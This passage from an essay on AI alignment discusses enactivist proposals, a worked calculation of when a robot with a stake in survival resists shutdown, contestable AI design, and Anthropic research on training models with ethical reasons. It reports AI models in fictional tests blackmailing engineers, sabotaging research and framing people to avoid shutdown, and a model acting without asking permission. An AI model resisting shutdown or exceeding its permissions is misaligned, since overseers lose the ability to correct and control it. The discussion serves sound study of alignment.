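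### Making AI more like us

Cannon thinks Russell has moved the difficulty up a level. The designer no longer specifies what people want, but still gives the machine the objective of finding out, and nothing guarantees that the machine will come to understand people better. Cannon traces this approach to the idea that intelligence is solving a given problem, which leaves out deciding what the problem is.

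His own proposal starts from enactivism, on which an organism's need to keep producing itself makes some things relevant to it and others not. The argument runs as follows:

1. What an entity values depends on what is relevant to it.
2. What is relevant to it depends on what kind of being it is.
3. So what it values depends on what kind of being it is.
4. Similar kinds of being will share values.
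5. So if AI systems were similar kinds of being to humans, they would share our values.

Cannon suggests AI could be like us in four ways. It would have a body, live in physical and social surroundings, extend its abilities with tools, and be a precarious living system that has to adapt to survive. If someone asked such a system to solve climate change, it should be better able to see that getting rid of humans wouldn't solve the problem they meant.

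He doesn't claim that this would make AI safe, since humans are very similar to one another and have still built nuclear weapons that threaten them all. He also accepts that building such a system would be much harder than working out the right decision theory for a machine. He thinks the two approaches are compatible but sees a possible trade-off between them, because the more an AI system resembled us, the less it would have the advantages of a tireless machine, which are part of the reason for building one.

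The fourth step is the weak one. Being alike may give two beings the same sense of what matters to each of them, but it doesn't make either care about the other. Two people who want the last place in a lifeboat agree about what is relevant, and that is why they are in conflict. Likeness also isn't clearly necessary for recognising what is relevant, since a vet can suspect chocolate when a dog is ill without being much like a dog.

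### A system with something to lose

Cannon's proposal also seems to give a machine a reason to resist being switched off. He quotes Thompson, who says an organism's "concern" is to keep on going. Russell's robot, by contrast, "has no interests of its own", so it loses nothing when its owner switches it off.

Suppose the robot also values staying on, by an amount *c* on the same scale, and that switching it off would be permanent. Acting at once is worth −2 + *c*. Asking is worth 6 + 0.6*c*, since there is a 60% chance that she will let it continue. Acting at once is better when *c* is more than 20, the same amount as the harm done by throwing out the letters. A robot that values staying on at 5 will still ask, but one that values it at 30 will act without asking her.

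So a stake in survival is dangerous only when it outweighs what people stand to lose. Svarc makes a similar point about power in *Defending Alignment*. A father needs some power to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always want more. Svarc suggests that future AI systems might have many goals, including deferring to people. A machine with a strong interest in staying alive could therefore still accept being switched off, as people sometimes accept death for the sake of others. But its designers would have to balance these goals correctly, and Cannon's proposal was supposed to make us less dependent on specifying goals correctly.

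Designers could make shutdown harmless by ensuring that the machine could later resume intact. That would weaken its reason to resist shutdown, but it would also remove the precariousness that, according to enactivists, makes things matter to an organism.

Leaving out the stake in survival wouldn't remove the reason to resist shutdown either. Russell's coffee-fetching robot has such a reason without any wish to survive. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes fictional tests in which AI models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. A typical reason was that decommissioning would end the model's ability to serve the goal it had been given. The coffee robot's reason ends when it delivers the coffee, whereas a system that worked to stay alive would have a reason to resist for as long as it existed.

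### Letting people object

Russell and Cannon both want a machine that can find out what is relevant to people. Kuilman, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *How to gain control and influence algorithms*, focus on the designers, who can't know in advance everything that will turn out to be relevant. They quote Alan Turing on the impossibility of writing rules for every situation. In his example, a driver has a rule to stop at red and go at green, then meets a traffic light showing both. Stopping may seem safest, but it could cause another problem later.

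Kuilman and colleagues therefore want AI systems to be contestable, meaning that the people a system affects can object to what it does. Writers on the subject usually have in mind challenges to particular decisions, such as a refused loan. Kuilman and colleagues want objections to lead to changes in the system itself, and they want designers to invite objections at every stage, including before the system is in use.

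An objection shows that something is wrong but not what. Kuilman and colleagues suggest that designers examine the context the system takes in, the goal it pursues and what is salient to it. One of their examples is a navigation system that sent drivers through wildfires in California. Its designers could ask whether it had any information about fires, whether it was minimising travel time without regard to danger, and whether it treated a road as fast because it was empty, when people might have fled. All three might have contributed. Kuilman and colleagues want a person to make this diagnosis, because a program that made it automatically would face the relevance problem itself.

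This should appeal to anyone who agrees with Jaeger and colleagues that an algorithm can't step outside the frame people have given it, since people would keep revising the frame. But the case for it doesn't depend on that view, because human designers miss things whether or not algorithms can step outside their frames.

Contestability works only if somebody notices the fault and can reach the designers. Kuilman and colleagues point out that recommendation systems are mostly aimed at adults but children use them too, so designers may not have consulted the children or their parents. An objection can also come too late. A driver who complains about the fire may help the next driver, but nobody could complain after an existential catastrophe. The method also depends on designers being able to change the system, so it can't replace a working off switch. Kuilman and colleagues argue for the method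 with examples and don't report a trial.

### Teaching models the reasons

Developers can also try to teach a model why it should behave in certain ways, so that it can judge well in situations its instructions don't cover. This might particularly appeal to people who, like Müller and Cannon, expect a very capable system to reflect on its goals.

Kutasov and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested this on the company's own models. They used fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can pursue its goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, did so in 22% of runs on average. The researchers then gave it various kinds of extra training:

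| Extra training | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons | 3% |
| About three times as many examples with reasons | 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising users who faced dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

To get the examples with reasons, the researchers instructed a model to think carefully about ethics, recorded its answers and removed the instruction before training. The examples of advice were the most impressive. They had about one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of similar dilemmas and did as well, although in these examples the user faced the dilemma and the AI only talked about it.

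The model trained on the advice also behaved better in other situations, doing best on a broader automated check for misbehaviour. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AIs that behaved well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

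It's less clear that the reasons caused all of the improvement. As the last step in preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The rewriting may have improved the answers in other ways too, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't fully explain several of their results. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewards cheating.

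The experiments also tested how models weigh considerations more than whether they notice them. The models that used blackmail often recognised what they were doing. One remarked that its plan "could be considered blackmail" and carried on, so training mostly had to make it give that fact more weight. The results are weaker evidence about situations like Ethan's visit on behalf of the cat rescue, where a model must first notice that there is a decision to make. Anthropic has used these methods on every model it has released since Opus 4.5, presumably including Opus 4.7, which still failed to ask whether it had permission.

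OpenAI is moving in a similar direction. On 29 October 2026, it reorganised its Model Spec, the public document on how it wants its models to behave, around five values. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the foundation is faithfulness to human intent, which means understanding what people want and value instead of following their words literally.

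Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants help comparing job offers. The model may consider that the user once said they wanted predictable hours, provided it shows this assumption and lets them correct it. Like the robot that announces its plan for the attic, the model gives the person a chance to stop a mistake. It can only show the assumptions it has identified, though the user may notice that something is missing from the list.

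OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec and that it is exploring ways to train them to understand the principles. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have answers that almost any principle would support, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. If he is right, this is a serious weakness, because a model most needs to understand the reasons when two of the five values conflict.
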